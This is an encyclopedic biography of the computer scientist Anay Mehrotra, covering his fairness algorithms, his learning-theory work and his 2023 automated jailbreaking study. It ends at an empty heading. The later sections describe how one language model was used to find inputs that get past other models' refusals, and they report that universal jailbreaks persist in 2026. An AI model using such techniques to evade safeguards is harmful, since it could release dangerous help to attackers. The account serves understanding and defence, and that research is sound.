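# Anay Mehrotra: Career and Research in Algorithmic Fairness, Language Model Security and Learning Theory

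## Education, positions and collaborators

Anay Mehrotra is a computer scientist who studies how machine-learning systems behave when their data are biased, incomplete or open to manipulation. He earned his doctorate at Yale University and is now a Motwani Postdoctoral Fellow at Stanford University. His first papers gave algorithms for limiting social bias in advertising, rankings and classifiers. A 2023 study of automated attacks on chatbots, which *WIRED* covered, brought him attention outside his field. His 2026 doctoral thesis covers missing data and a mathematical model of how a machine might learn to produce language.

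Mehrotra's Stanford University biography, *Anay Mehrotra*, lists Amin Saberi as his host. It dates from about June 2026, and there is no sign that he has moved since. His Motwani postdoctoral fellowship supports early-career researchers in theoretical computer science. Stanford's theoretical computer scientists set it up in 2017 in honour of Rajeev Motwani, with a grant from the Motwani-Jadeja Foundation, and earlier fellows have gone on to universities including Berkeley, Chicago and Sydney. The Stanford Computer Science Theory Group lists Mehrotra in *Motwani Post-docs* without dates, so it is uncertain when his term began.

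### The fields behind the work

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to correct unequal treatment. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a trait such as gender or race that a fairness rule uses to sort people. A program can treat groups unequally even without using that trait. For example, if a firm trains a program on evaluations by managers who marked women down, the program will also mark women down.

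Much of the difficulty is deciding what "fair" should mean. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified for a job. A program that makes no errors selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Forcing the rates to match means rejecting qualified men or selecting unqualified women. And if the recorded qualifications reflect biased judgments, the program is error-free only according to those records.

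Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a program can learn from data, and from how much. A textbook case gives the flavour. A program has to pick one of N candidate rules for telling spam from ordinary mail. One of the rules is perfect, and the program takes any rule that fits all m of its examples. A bad rule, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of all mail, survives m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most N bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most N·e^(−εm). To push that chance below δ, it is enough to have

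m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln N + ln(1/δ)).

With 1,000 rules, a 5% error rate and 99% confidence, 231 examples are enough. This guarantee depends on the examples being independent draws from the same stream of mail the program will later sort. Such assumptions often fail in practice. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it made the loan, so its records leave out everyone it refused. Stanford describes Mehrotra's research as concerning settings where standard assumptions like this one fail.

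Developers train a large language model on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment; the software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way. Developers then train the model further to be useful and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway.

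### From Kanpur to Yale

Mehrotra was an undergraduate at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, a public engineering university in northern India. The institute gave him its Sri Binay Kumar Sinha Award, which he described on his homepage in 2024 as an award for the best undergraduate project on a societal problem. He also represented Kanpur at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which university teams write programs to solve algorithmic problems within a time limit.

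By the spring of 2024 he was a fourth-year doctoral student at Yale, which means he started in 2020. Besides Yale and Kanpur, he listed four places where he had worked, or was then working, on algorithms and machine learning: EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne; Microsoft Research; Hudson River Trading, a New York algorithmic trading firm; and Robust Intelligence, a start-up that tested AI models for security weaknesses. He gave no dates for them. Robust Intelligence is the most visible of the four in his public record, because the jailbreaking study came out of his work there.

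On the same homepage he described his subject as learning algorithms that interact with people, data pipelines and other algorithms, any of which can suffer from "societal biases, (structured) errors, and adversarial manipulations". This broad description covers biased scores in a hiring process, records that are missing for a reason and hostile prompts. These are all faults in an algorithm's input, and in each case one can ask which guarantees still hold. The description is also a tidy summary, made in retrospect, of papers that came out of separate collaborations.

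### Advisers and coauthors

Amin Karbasi and Manolis Zampetakis supervised Mehrotra's doctorate; his homepage and Stanford biography both list only these two supervisors. Much of his earlier work has other senior authors. His main coauthors during his research on fairness were Nisheeth Vishnoi, who works on algorithms and optimisation, and L. Elisa Celis, who works on fairness in automated systems. They led the Yale group on bias in AI to which he contributed.

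That group also built prototypes, including an image search that returns a gender-balanced set of pictures, a politically balanced newsfeed and an auction platform for gender-balanced advertising. Some of its tools were used outside the group, including a method for electing balanced committees in Swiss elections and a classification algorithm in IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. Mehrotra was one of seven contributors under the two professors, and these achievements belong to the whole group. His own part is easier to see in the papers on advertising, ranking and classification.

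Karbasi, whose interests range from optimisation to the reliability of large models, worked with Mehrotra on the jailbreaking study and later on the theory of language generation. Zampetakis also worked on the jailbreaking study, but his research overlaps with Mehrotra's mainly on missing data. He studies statistical estimation from samples that a biased process has filtered.

Two younger theorists, Alkis Kalavasis and Grigoris Velegkas, have been closer to Mehrotra's equals. In November 2024, when all three were at Yale, they studied the conflict between requiring a language model to produce only valid text and requiring it to capture the full richness of the language, in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024). Kalavasis has also worked with Mehrotra on causal inference, and so has contributed to both halves of what became Mehrotra's thesis. Velegkas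 has been Mehrotra's steadiest collaborator on language generation. In 2025 the two published a paper with Karbasi and Steve Hanneke on what happens when one merges two collections of languages. A year later, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) studied learning from contaminated examples in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*.

Mehrotra's move to Stanford added Amin Saberi to his collaborators. Saberi directs the lab where Mehrotra is a postdoctoral fellow. Stanford University, in *Amin Saberi*, describes him as a professor of management science and engineering who designs and analyses algorithms, with applications in economics, market design and machine learning. The university also lists Velegkas, now a research scientist at Google Research, on the lab's roster.

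Stanford University announced a day of talks on language generation at the lab for 6 March 2026 (*Language Generation Day*, 2026). Jon Kleinberg, whose 2024 paper with Sendhil Mullainathan started the subject, was scheduled to speak for the first hour. In May, Kleinberg, Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas released *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026), on what a generator can still do when it cannot remember every example.

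The order of names does not show how much of this joint work is Mehrotra's. Theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically, and all the theory papers mentioned here do so.

### The prize and the thesis

According to Stanford's biography, Mehrotra won a Best Paper Award at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), which COLT (2025) describes as the leading conference on the theory of machine learning and artificial intelligence. The biography doesn't name the paper, but Mamali, a Yale doctoral student and coauthor, lists the 2025 award in *Katerina Mamali* as being for *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* She wrote the paper with Yang Cai, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zampetakis.

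*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* is a paper in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate cause from association. It concerns the average treatment effect, which is the difference between the average outcome if everyone received a treatment and the average outcome if no one did. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers usually assume unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Doctors break that assumption when they give a drug to the patients they privately judge to be sickest, and a naive comparison would then make the drug look worse than it is. Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) asked when the data still determine the effect without unconfoundedness, and showed that under some further conditions a finite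 sample is enough to estimate it.

The thesis, *Learning Theory in the Wild: Foundations of Missing Data and Language Generation*, followed in May 2026. Its second subject is language generation in the limit, a formal game in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new, valid strings. Both subjects involve learning from incomplete information. A statistician with a filtered sample never observes the cases that the filter removed, and a generator in the formal game sees only valid strings and is never told when one of its own outputs is wrong.

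Li, Han and colleagues (2026) cited the thesis within months, in September 2026. Their paper, *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, refers readers to the second part of the thesis for a broader account of language generation and its variants. This is a single citation from specialists in the same small area, but it suggests that they use the thesis as a survey as well as a record of Mehrotra's own results.

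### Tutorial, workshop and reading group

On 30 June 2025, the opening day of that year's COLT in Lyon, Mehrotra was one of five presenters of a tutorial on language generation in the limit. The others, according to COLT's *Conference on Learning Theory* (2025), were Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju, Charlotte Peale and Velegkas. Charikar and Pabbaraju had released their own paper on the subject in November 2024, the same month that Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas released theirs, so the tutorial brought together two teams that had been working on the same problem in parallel.

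Mehrotra next organised a workshop with a wider scope, *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*, with Kalavasis, Zampetakis and Andrew Ilyas. It took place in San Diego on 6 December 2025 as part of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In their summary, the organisers listed three problems, which were distribution shift, where a system meets data unlike those it learned from, chatbots that are vulnerable to jailbreaks, and users who game algorithms. They asked how to build reliable systems when data are missing, corrupted or strategically manipulated. Mehrotra had described his own research in similar terms the year before.

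At Stanford he runs a weekly reading group with Saberi and Velegkas called REFORM, short for "Rethinking Foundations of Real-world ML". Its premise is that people have put machine-learning systems into use faster than anyone has explained them. According to Stanford University's *REFORM*, the group aims to find theoretical models that explain unexpected behaviour and predict new behaviour that experiments can test. Each week one or more volunteers present a small set of papers for 20 to 30 minutes, at a level a second-year doctoral student can follow, and the group then discusses open problems.

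The group is older than Mehrotra's fellowship may be. Its meetings go back to October 2024, and an earlier page for REFORM stood on Ilyas's website, so there is no good ground for calling Mehrotra its founder. The first sessions dealt with scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size and its data, and with the choice of training data. Stanford University, in *REFORM Schedule and Past Meetings*, shows a turn to safety in the autumn of 2025, with six meetings between 9 October and 13 November:

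- monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble
- jailbreaking, and ways of drawing out abilities that a model does not readily display
- hallucinations
- privacy, and the memorisation of training data
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere
- out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws on facts from its training that the prompt does not supply

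Mehrotra has published on jailbreaking and hallucination, two of the seminar's topics, though a schedule is not evidence of its organiser's opinions. In 2026 the group returned to more basic questions. It spent the winter on how training unfolds and why large models generalise at all, and the spring on the internal structure of language models and ways to compress them. The last session before the summer break, on 28 May, was about reasoning.

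## Algorithms for fair advertising, ranking and classification

Mehrotra's research began with programs that place advertisements, rank job candidates and decide who gets a loan. He wrote a series of papers on them between 2019 and 2024, mostly with Celis, Vishnoi or both. The papers use much the same method. He and his co-authors define what the decision-maker wants to maximise, such as revenue or accuracy, add a fairness rule that excludes some solutions, and prove how much the rule reduces the achievable maximum. The problem they address changes from competition between advertisers at first to biased scores, wrong protected attributes and missing outcomes later.

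### Advertising auctions

When someone opens a web page, the site holds an automatic auction for the advertising space. Advertisers set a budget and describe the audience they want, and the platform bids for them. These auctions can skew who sees an advertisement. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found in 2018 that a neutral advertisement for careers in science and engineering reached 20% more men than women on Facebook, although 52% of the users were women.

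Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, give an example of how this can happen unintentionally. Suppose a clothing firm wants to reach only women and an employer wants to reach everybody. Each has $30 and bids $1 for every user it wants. Men and women visit the site alternately, and a coin toss settles ties. The employer wins every man, since nobody else bids for men, and about half of the women. After 40 visits it has reached 20 men and 10 women and has no money left. The employer bid the same amount for men and women, but the clothing firm's bids made women harder to reach.

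The authors' remedy is to limit how lopsided an advertiser's audience can be. Let q_ij be the probability that the next user is of type j and that advertiser i wins the auction. The platform then requires

ℓ_ij ≤ q_ij / (q_i1 + … + q_im) ≤ u_ij,

where m is the number of user types. The fraction in the middle is the share of advertiser i's audience that is of type j. Setting ℓ to 0.5 for the employer and for women would mean that women make up at least half of the people who see the job ad. The platform can leave the clothing firm free to go on targeting women, and the employer can still bid more for women who are looking for work.

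Without these limits, the most profitable auction is the one the economist Roger Myerson described in 1981. The platform turns each bid v into an adjusted bid, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability that this advertiser values the user at less than v and f is the corresponding density. The highest adjusted bid wins. Celis and colleagues proved that the most profitable auction within the limits differs only by a constant α_ij, which the platform adds to advertiser i's adjusted bid whenever the user is of type j. In the example, the employer would get a bonus when a woman visits. Advertisers still have no reason to misstate what a user is worth to them. The proof assumes that their valuations are independent and satisfy a regularity condition.

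Finding the right constants is harder, because revenue is not a concave function of them, so a search that keeps moving uphill has no guarantee of finding the maximum. The algorithm therefore searches over audiences instead. Tossing a coin to choose between two auctions with different audiences gives the average of their audiences and the average of their revenues. The best auction for that average audience must earn at least as much, so revenue is a concave function of the audience and an uphill search works. A further search recovers the constants that produce the chosen audience. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best revenue grows roughly as 1/ε².

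The authors ran their test on about 20 million bids that advertisers placed on Yahoo's top 1,000 keywords in 2002 and 2003. The data did not include users' gender, so they used pairs of related keywords to represent two types of user. They kept the 3,282 pairs on which the ordinary auction gave lopsided results. When they required every advertiser to win equally often on both keywords, the platform lost less than 5% of its revenue, and each advertiser's total audience stayed about the same size.

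The cost is low because a tiny difference in bids can completely skew an audience, and such a skew is cheap to undo. If one advertiser bids 1.01 for men and 0.99 for women, and a rival bids 1 for both, the first advertiser reaches only men, and balancing its audience costs the platform about 1% of revenue. The cost would be higher where advertisers value two groups very differently. The authors also noted that their model does not account for campaigns starting and stopping at different times, and that an advertiser could satisfy the rule with an ad designed to appeal only to men. They had not tested the auction on a live platform.

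The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and won a best student paper award at a workshop. Later in 2019, *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination* cited it and looked at the problem from the bidder's side.

### Ranking under implicit bias

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2020) studies rankings based on scores that may be biased, such as a recruiter's ratings of candidates. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi adopted a model of unconscious bias from Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in which every candidate has a latent utility w, their true value to the selector. The selector sees w for members of group A but only βw for members of the disadvantaged group B, where β is less than 1. If a candidate belongs to two disadvantaged groups, the factors multiply, so with factors of 0.5 and 0.8 the selector sees only 0.4w.

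One common response is the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League introduced in 2002 for coaching jobs. It requires a club to interview at least one candidate from an under-represented group. An example with four candidates shows its effect in the model. Group A has latent utilities of 10 and 6, group B has 9 and 5, and β is 0.5. The selector sees B's candidates as 4.5 and 2.5, so picks the two from A, for a true value of 16. If the selector must take at least one member of B, the choice is 10 and 9, for a true value of 19, the highest of any pair.

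For a ranking, the authors extended this to a minimum number of members of B in the top k positions, for every k. They proved that the right minimums always recover the best possible ranking in this model. These minimums are the numbers of members of B in the top one, top two and so on of the true best ranking. Bias shrinks the perceived value of everyone in B by the same factor, so the selector still orders the members of each group correctly. The minimums correct the errors in comparisons between the groups. The same minimums work for every β between 0 and 1.

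Of course, a selector who knew the true best ranking would not need the rule. The authors therefore looked for minimums that anyone could set in advance. If both groups' latent utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the expected number of B's members in the true top k is

k · m_B / (m_A + m_B),

where m_A and m_B are the sizes of the groups. This suggests giving B a share of the top places equal to its share of the candidates. For utilities spread uniformly between 0 and 1, Celis and colleagues proved that this proportional rule recovers almost all of the lost value as the ranking gets longer, under mild conditions on how quickly lower places lose importance.

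Suppose each group has 500 candidates, there are 100 places, and β is 0.5. No member of B can score above 0.5, so the selector takes the top fifth of A, whose latent utilities average about 0.9. Under the proportional rule, the selector takes the top tenth of each group, and the average rises to about 0.95, which is roughly the best an unbiased selector could do.

The rule can do harm when it reserves more places for a group than the group's latent utilities justify. Suppose there is no bias, A has 10 and 6 as before, and B has 5 and 4. A free choice gives a total of 16, while the rule forces the selector to replace the 6 with the 5, giving 15. This does not contradict the theorem, because the true top two contains nobody from B and the right minimum is therefore zero. The rule would cause the same loss with β at 0.5, but it would not reduce the total if there were no bias and B had 9 and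 5. The proportional rule avoids this harm on average only if the two groups are alike in latent utility, and a selector who sees only biased scores cannot check this directly.

The authors tested the rule on the exam scores of 384,977 applicants to the Indian Institutes of Technology in 2009, where men averaged 30.79 points and women 21.24. Treating these scores as latent utilities, they simulated a recruiter who ranks the top 100 of 1,000 candidates with a known bias against women. The rule raised the value of the ranking considerably as long as the minimum did not exceed women's share of the candidates, and with the best minimum, the value came close to the ideal. Without bias, the rule lowered the value only slightly unless the minimum was very high. Simulations with citation counts, which are far more unequal than exam scores, gave similar results.

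They also compared the rule with a real policy. In 2018 the institutes, including Mehrotra's own, created extra seats so that women would make up at least 14% of each course. They assumed that the exam understated women's ability, and raised women's scores until the averages for men and women matched. Minimum shares for women of 11% to 19.4% then increased the average latent utility of the admitted students, most of all at 15%. The extra-seats policy lowered the average, though its designers had not set out to maximise it. The result depends on the assumed correction, and they acknowledged that anyone who takes the scores as accurate would expect a minimum to lower the average. They also pointed out that a manager determined not to hire from a group can ignore any shortlist.

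Mehrotra returned to the model several times. In *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2021), he and three coauthors studied how the rule affects a selector's bias over many rounds of decisions. In *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022), Mehrotra, Bary Pradelski and Vishnoi argued for separate minimums for people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

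### Wrong protected attributes

All of these rules require knowing each person's group. But people misreport or omit their protected attributes, and software that fills the gaps makes mistakes. Earlier work had mostly treated such errors as random. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) instead assumed that an adversary chooses the errors. The adversary has unlimited computing power, sees all the training data and knows how the learning algorithm works. It can pick any η fraction of the records and change their protected attributes to anything. In the basic model it cannot change the other features or the outcomes, but they showed that their guarantee also holds if it can.

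They measured fairness as a ratio between groups. For acceptance rates, it is the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's, so 1 means equal rates. Using only the corrupted data, they aimed to come close to the most accurate classifier whose ratio is at least a threshold τ.

Accuracy is easier to guarantee than fairness, because changing a fraction η of the records can change any classifier's measured error by at most η. The adversary can make the chosen classifier look better by up to η and the best fair classifier look worse by up to η. With enough data, the classifier with the lowest measured error is therefore at most about 2η less accurate than the best fair classifier, provided that one is among the options.

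Fairness is harder to protect because changing a few records can greatly alter a small group's measured acceptance rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to group B, and a classifier accepts 5 of them. An adversary who can alter 1% of the records can relabel 10 of B's rejected applicants as members of group A. In the altered data, B's acceptance rate doubles from 25% to 50%. If B had 200 members, with 100 accepted, the same number of changes would raise its rate only from 50% to about 53%.

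The authors' algorithm therefore considers only classifiers that accept a reasonable number of people from every group. Let λ be a lower bound on the fraction of the whole population that the best fair classifier accepts from any one group. If η is below λ/2, the fairness ratio falls short of τ by at most about

8ητ / (λ − 2η).

Celis and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better. No algorithm can guarantee an accuracy loss below η, and any algorithm with a substantially better fairness guarantee must give up far more accuracy. Without a known λ, even a tiny amount of corruption rules out any useful guarantee of both accuracy and fairness, except for very simple classes of classifier. In the proofs, the adversary produces the same data from two populations that each have a good classifier but have none that is good for both.

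A fairness rule can still offer a guarantee when some protected attributes are wrong, but the guarantee weakens quickly as errors increase. With τ at 0.8, a threshold that US regulators use as a rule of thumb in hiring, and λ at 0.1, the formula allows a tolerable shortfall of about 0.07 if 0.1% of the records are wrong. If 1% are wrong, it allows a shortfall of 0.8, which is as large as τ and so leaves no guarantee. The user also has to supply η and λ.

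The algorithm did better in tests than this worst case. On artificial data with 5% of the protected attributes altered, it had an accuracy of 99.9% and a fairness ratio of 0.80. An earlier method by Celis, Vishnoi and two coauthors, which assumes random errors, had the same ratio but an accuracy of only 80%. The results were less clear-cut on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would not reoffend. The adversary altered the recorded gender of 3.5% of the defendants. An unconstrained classifier had an accuracy of 67% and a ratio of 0.80. The new algorithm raised the ratio to 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the adversary's strategy, with an accuracy of 60% or 61%. Each rival method did worse against at least one of the two strategies, though none was worse in every respect.

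In *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2021), Mehrotra and Celis extended the work on unreliable protected attributes to choosing a set of candidates. Mehrotra and Vishnoi extended it to rankings in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022).

### Outcomes a lender never sees

Even with perfect records of protected attributes, a bank doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If it starts out too pessimistic about a group, it lends to few of them and learns little that could correct its view. Lending to everyone for a while would fill the gap, but it would also produce many bad loans, which can hurt the borrowers as well as the bank.

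*Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) proposes a controlled way to collect the missing outcomes. In each round, the bank separates applicants with familiar profiles, for which it has enough past outcomes to judge, from those with unfamiliar ones. For the familiar profiles, it trains a classifier on past outcomes, reweighted to correct for which applicants it accepted before. It also accepts a limited number of applicants with unfamiliar profiles and observes their outcomes, until it has enough for those profiles to count as familiar.

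A cap on bad loans determines how many unfamiliar applicants the bank can accept. Suppose the bank wants at most 15% of its loans to fail, and its classifier keeps failures among familiar applicants to 10%. If it accepts 850 familiar applicants, it expects at most 85 failures. It can then accept 50 unfamiliar ones, because even if all 50 default, there are 135 failures among 900 loans, which is exactly 15%. The general formula is

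unfamiliar accepted = familiar accepted × (α − α′) / (1 − α),

where α is the overall cap and α′ is the cap for familiar applicants.

The bank can use any method to choose the unfamiliar applicants, as long as every profile has some chance of being chosen. It might favour those the classifier rates highly, on the assumption that a very good credit record means much the same in any group. That choice could carry over the classifier's biases, so the authors also offered a version that gives more weight to groups missing from the familiar profiles.

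Keswani and colleagues proved that, with enough applicants per round, the bank stays within its cap in every round with high probability. Among familiar profiles, the classifier performs at least about as well for each group as any earlier classifier did. In the long run, it performs about as well as a classifier trained on complete data. The weakness of this long-run guarantee is that it takes effect only once every profile has had time to become familiar, which takes at least 10,000 rounds if a group has 10,000 possible profiles. The number of applicants needed per round also grows with the number of profiles, unless the method can share information between similar profiles.

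The tests were much shorter, at 40 rounds. They used census-type data for about 251,000 people in California, with an income above $50,000 standing in for creditworthiness and race as the protected attribute. A good loan earned 200 and a bad one lost 500, with bad loans capped at 15%.

| Method | Average revenue per round (thousands) | Share of loans that were bad | Racial gap in acceptance of creditworthy applicants |
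|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on complete data | 75.7 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Fairness rule without exploration | 71.1 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Exploration without fairness rules | 71.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Exploration with fairness rules | 74.1 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Exploration with fairness rules earned about 2% less revenue than the unattainable ideal of complete data, and it halved the racial gap. Three earlier methods earned far less, and two of them lost money, although one of those had an even smaller gap. The revenue advantage over imposing a fairness rule without exploring is less certain, because the difference was 3,000 per round and the standard error for the exploring method was about 12,000.

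A second test used German credit records, with gender as the protected attribute. The exploring method with fairness rules earned 8,800 per round, the fairness rule alone earned 8,700, and both had a gender gap of 0.06. One earlier method earned 9,700, but 24% of its loans were bad. The dataset had only 1,000 entries, which the authors resampled to fill the rounds, so the test gave little evidence about learning from new applicants.

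The approach works only if the bank can make new loans and wait for the results. Mehrotra's later work on missing data deals with cases where the statistician can use only existing records.

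## The jailbreaking study and his public statements on AI safety

Mehrotra's best-known paper deals with people who try to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. His 2021 work on fair classification also involved an adversary, but a mathematical one that he and his coauthors used to prove what an algorithm can guarantee in the worst case.

A jailbreak is a request phrased to get a chatbot to give an answer it would otherwise refuse, such as instructions for building a bomb. The user doesn't need to break into a computer or alter the model. Jailbreaks work because developers teach a model to refuse mainly by example, and it may fail to recognise a harmful request that doesn't resemble those examples. Many developers therefore add other safeguards, such as standing instructions that accompany every conversation and separate programs that screen requests and answers.

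### How the study came about

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues showed in *Tree of Attacks* that language models could automatically find inputs that got past the refusals of leading models of the time. The paper came out in December 2023 and appeared at NeurIPS the following year.

The paper has seven authors. Mehrotra, then a doctoral student, was the only one to list both Yale and the security start-up Robust Intelligence as affiliations. Paul Kassianik, Blaine Nelson, Hyrum Anderson and Yaron Singer, the company's chief executive, worked at Robust Intelligence. The other two were Mehrotra's advisers, Zampetakis, who listed Yale, and Karbasi, who listed Yale and Google Research. Karbasi also discussed the study with Singer for Robust Intelligence's *AI Security Interview Series*. The series introduced Karbasi as a Yale professor and a coauthor, so there is no sign that he held a post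 at the company.

Unlike Mehrotra's theory papers, this one does not list its authors alphabetically. His name comes first, which in machine learning usually means he did the largest share of the work.

The authors said they wanted to understand how far developers can rely on their alignment methods. They used "alignment" for everything a developer does to prevent undesirable output, including training, standing instructions and filters. Many people in AI safety use the word more broadly, for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. The study is about people misusing a model, and it barely addresses models that pursue harmful goals of their own.

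### Announcement and press coverage

Robust Intelligence announced the results on 5 December 2023 in *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs*. The company wrote that the weakness seemed to be universal among large language models and that it saw no obvious patch. It hoped developers would use the research to understand the security of their own models. The company also used the announcement to promote its AI Firewall, a product that checks a model's inputs and outputs.

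The word "universal" overstated the evidence, because the researchers had tested a limited number of models that differed a good deal. According to *Researchers Use AI in New Automated LLM Jailbreaking Method*, an article on the news site Techstrong.ai, the researchers found Meta's Llama clearly harder to jailbreak than the models from OpenAI and Google. They thought this might be because Llama often refused to follow a user's precise instructions when a request was harmful.

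*WIRED* covered the study on the day of the announcement, and the security press followed within days. Help Net Security's *Researchers automated jailbreaking of LLMs with other LLMs* repeated the company's view that there was no obvious fix. Dark Reading's *Researchers Use AI to Jailbreak ChatGPT, Other LLMs* (2023) noted that several groups had found ways to manipulate language models in the preceding months, and that in October a team at the University of Pennsylvania had released its own way of using one model to jailbreak another. According to Dark Reading, such research was important because many organisations were rushing to build language models into their products with little thought for security.

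Singer told Techstrong.ai that companies should assess a model's risks themselves before using it, and should add safeguards that work with whatever model they choose. His company sold both kinds of help, but the advice doesn't depend on that. If training leaves gaps, a business should plan for its chatbot being jailbroken. An online shop, for example, could deny its chatbot access to other customers' records, so that a jailbreak wouldn't expose them.

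Mehrotra was not a public spokesman for the study. Techstrong.ai quoted Kassianik and Singer, Dark Reading quoted the paper, and the company's interview featured Karbasi and Singer.

### The argument over publishing

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the maker privately and wait for a repair before publishing. This works less well for language models, because a developer may block the reported inputs without fixing the underlying weakness. For example, earlier in 2023, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and his coauthors told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about a different kind of jailbreak before publishing it. Fast Company reported that the warning gave the companies time to stop the exact attacks in the paper, but not such attacks in general. Kolter said his team had thousands more attacks.

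The best argument for publishing is that developers need examples of failure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training, in which a developer attacks its own model and trains it to handle the attacks properly. Almost all leading developers use this method. They can train only against kinds of failure they know about, so outsiders who find new ones give them more to train against. Publication also informs businesses that buy access to a model and might otherwise take the developer's word for its security.

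Private reports could give developers the examples without informing anyone else. But a developer is under less pressure to act on a private report, and its competitors may never learn that they have the same problem.

The argument against publishing is that attackers can use the research too. Automation strengthens this argument because an attacker no longer needs the skill or patience to work out a jailbreak by hand. The lack of an obvious patch does too, because attackers could keep using the research long after developers had read it.

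Mehrotra and colleagues addressed the issue in a short statement on the paper's broader impact. They acknowledged that their work could help people extract harmful content from models with fewer resources. They nevertheless considered it important to release their findings in full, because open research on vulnerabilities draws attention and money to protecting models. They expected this to matter more as people used language models for more than stand-alone chatbots. They also listed three things that limited the harm:

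- They had reported their findings to the "respective organizations", which they did not name.
- Using their software took some technical knowledge.
- They had published only a handful of successful jailbreaks.

The first of these is hard to assess because the statement gives no date for the reports and describes no response. The second fits awkwardly with the paper's introduction, where the authors argue that automated attacks are a serious concern partly because people with no understanding of language models can use them. Both can be true, since running a program takes some skill even if the user doesn't understand it, but that skill is a modest barrier. The third prevents readers from copying a long list of jailbreaks, but it does less to stop someone who can run the software, which the authors also released.

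A better defence of publishing the study is that it added only a limited amount to what attackers already had. The Pennsylvania team's method was public, and Mehrotra and his coauthors described their work as making existing methods more efficient. Withholding it would have kept an improvement from attackers but also deprived developers of a more demanding test. Publishing seems a reasonable trade-off for the models of 2023.

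The same decision would be harder now, because a jailbroken model can do more damage. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some researchers have become more careful about what they publish. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares how well leading models resist misuse, went to AI companies in full first, and its public version leaves out operational details. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the complete text. This preserves most of the benefit for developers and keeps the details from casual attackers, but researchers without an established name may find it harder to get the full report and build on it.

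### How well safeguards hold in 2026

Safeguards have improved a great deal since the study, but skilled attackers can still get past most of them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models and works with developers to improve them, compares two leading models released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the better-protected model. AISI's testers still found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they examined.

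The 40-fold increase applies to one pair of models and one kind of request. AISI found that protection varied between models and that only certain categories of harmful request required the extra effort. A model that is hard to jailbreak for biological information may be much easier to jailbreak on another subject.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues also concluded that developers had made progress but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. They wrote that developers keep updating their models in response to new attacks, while attackers keep looking for others. Developers increasingly use several layers of protection, so a filter may still catch a request that gets past the model's training. Filters are among the more effective measures, although they take extra computing power and some attacks defeat them too. Companies can also watch for suspicious users and close their accounts,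 but this can hinder safety research, since someone testing a model for weaknesses may look much like someone trying to exploit them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) similarly concludes that experts and automated methods can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading AI systems, though with much greater effort than before. It cites a large competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products.

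The tests for the *AI Security Leaderboard* that month showed how far companies had diverged. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak the researchers tried, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were vulnerable to many. This is the best result for safeguards so far. It is compatible with the more pessimistic findings because the researchers tested combinations of common, known jailbreaks, while AISI's experts ran a harder test, with time to look for a way past each particular model.

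These results support part of what Robust Intelligence wrote in 2023, since nobody has found a complete fix. But the company also reported that more capable models were easier to break, which has not held as a general rule. Some of the most capable models of 2026 are among the hardest to jailbreak, which suggests that a developer's effort matters more than how capable its model is.

Refusals also don't prevent misuse of some models that anyone can download, because a user with a copy can retrain it to stop refusing and then doesn't need a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best downloadable models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Safeguards on a closed model can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but may not prevent it for long.

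### What Mehrotra has said about AI safety

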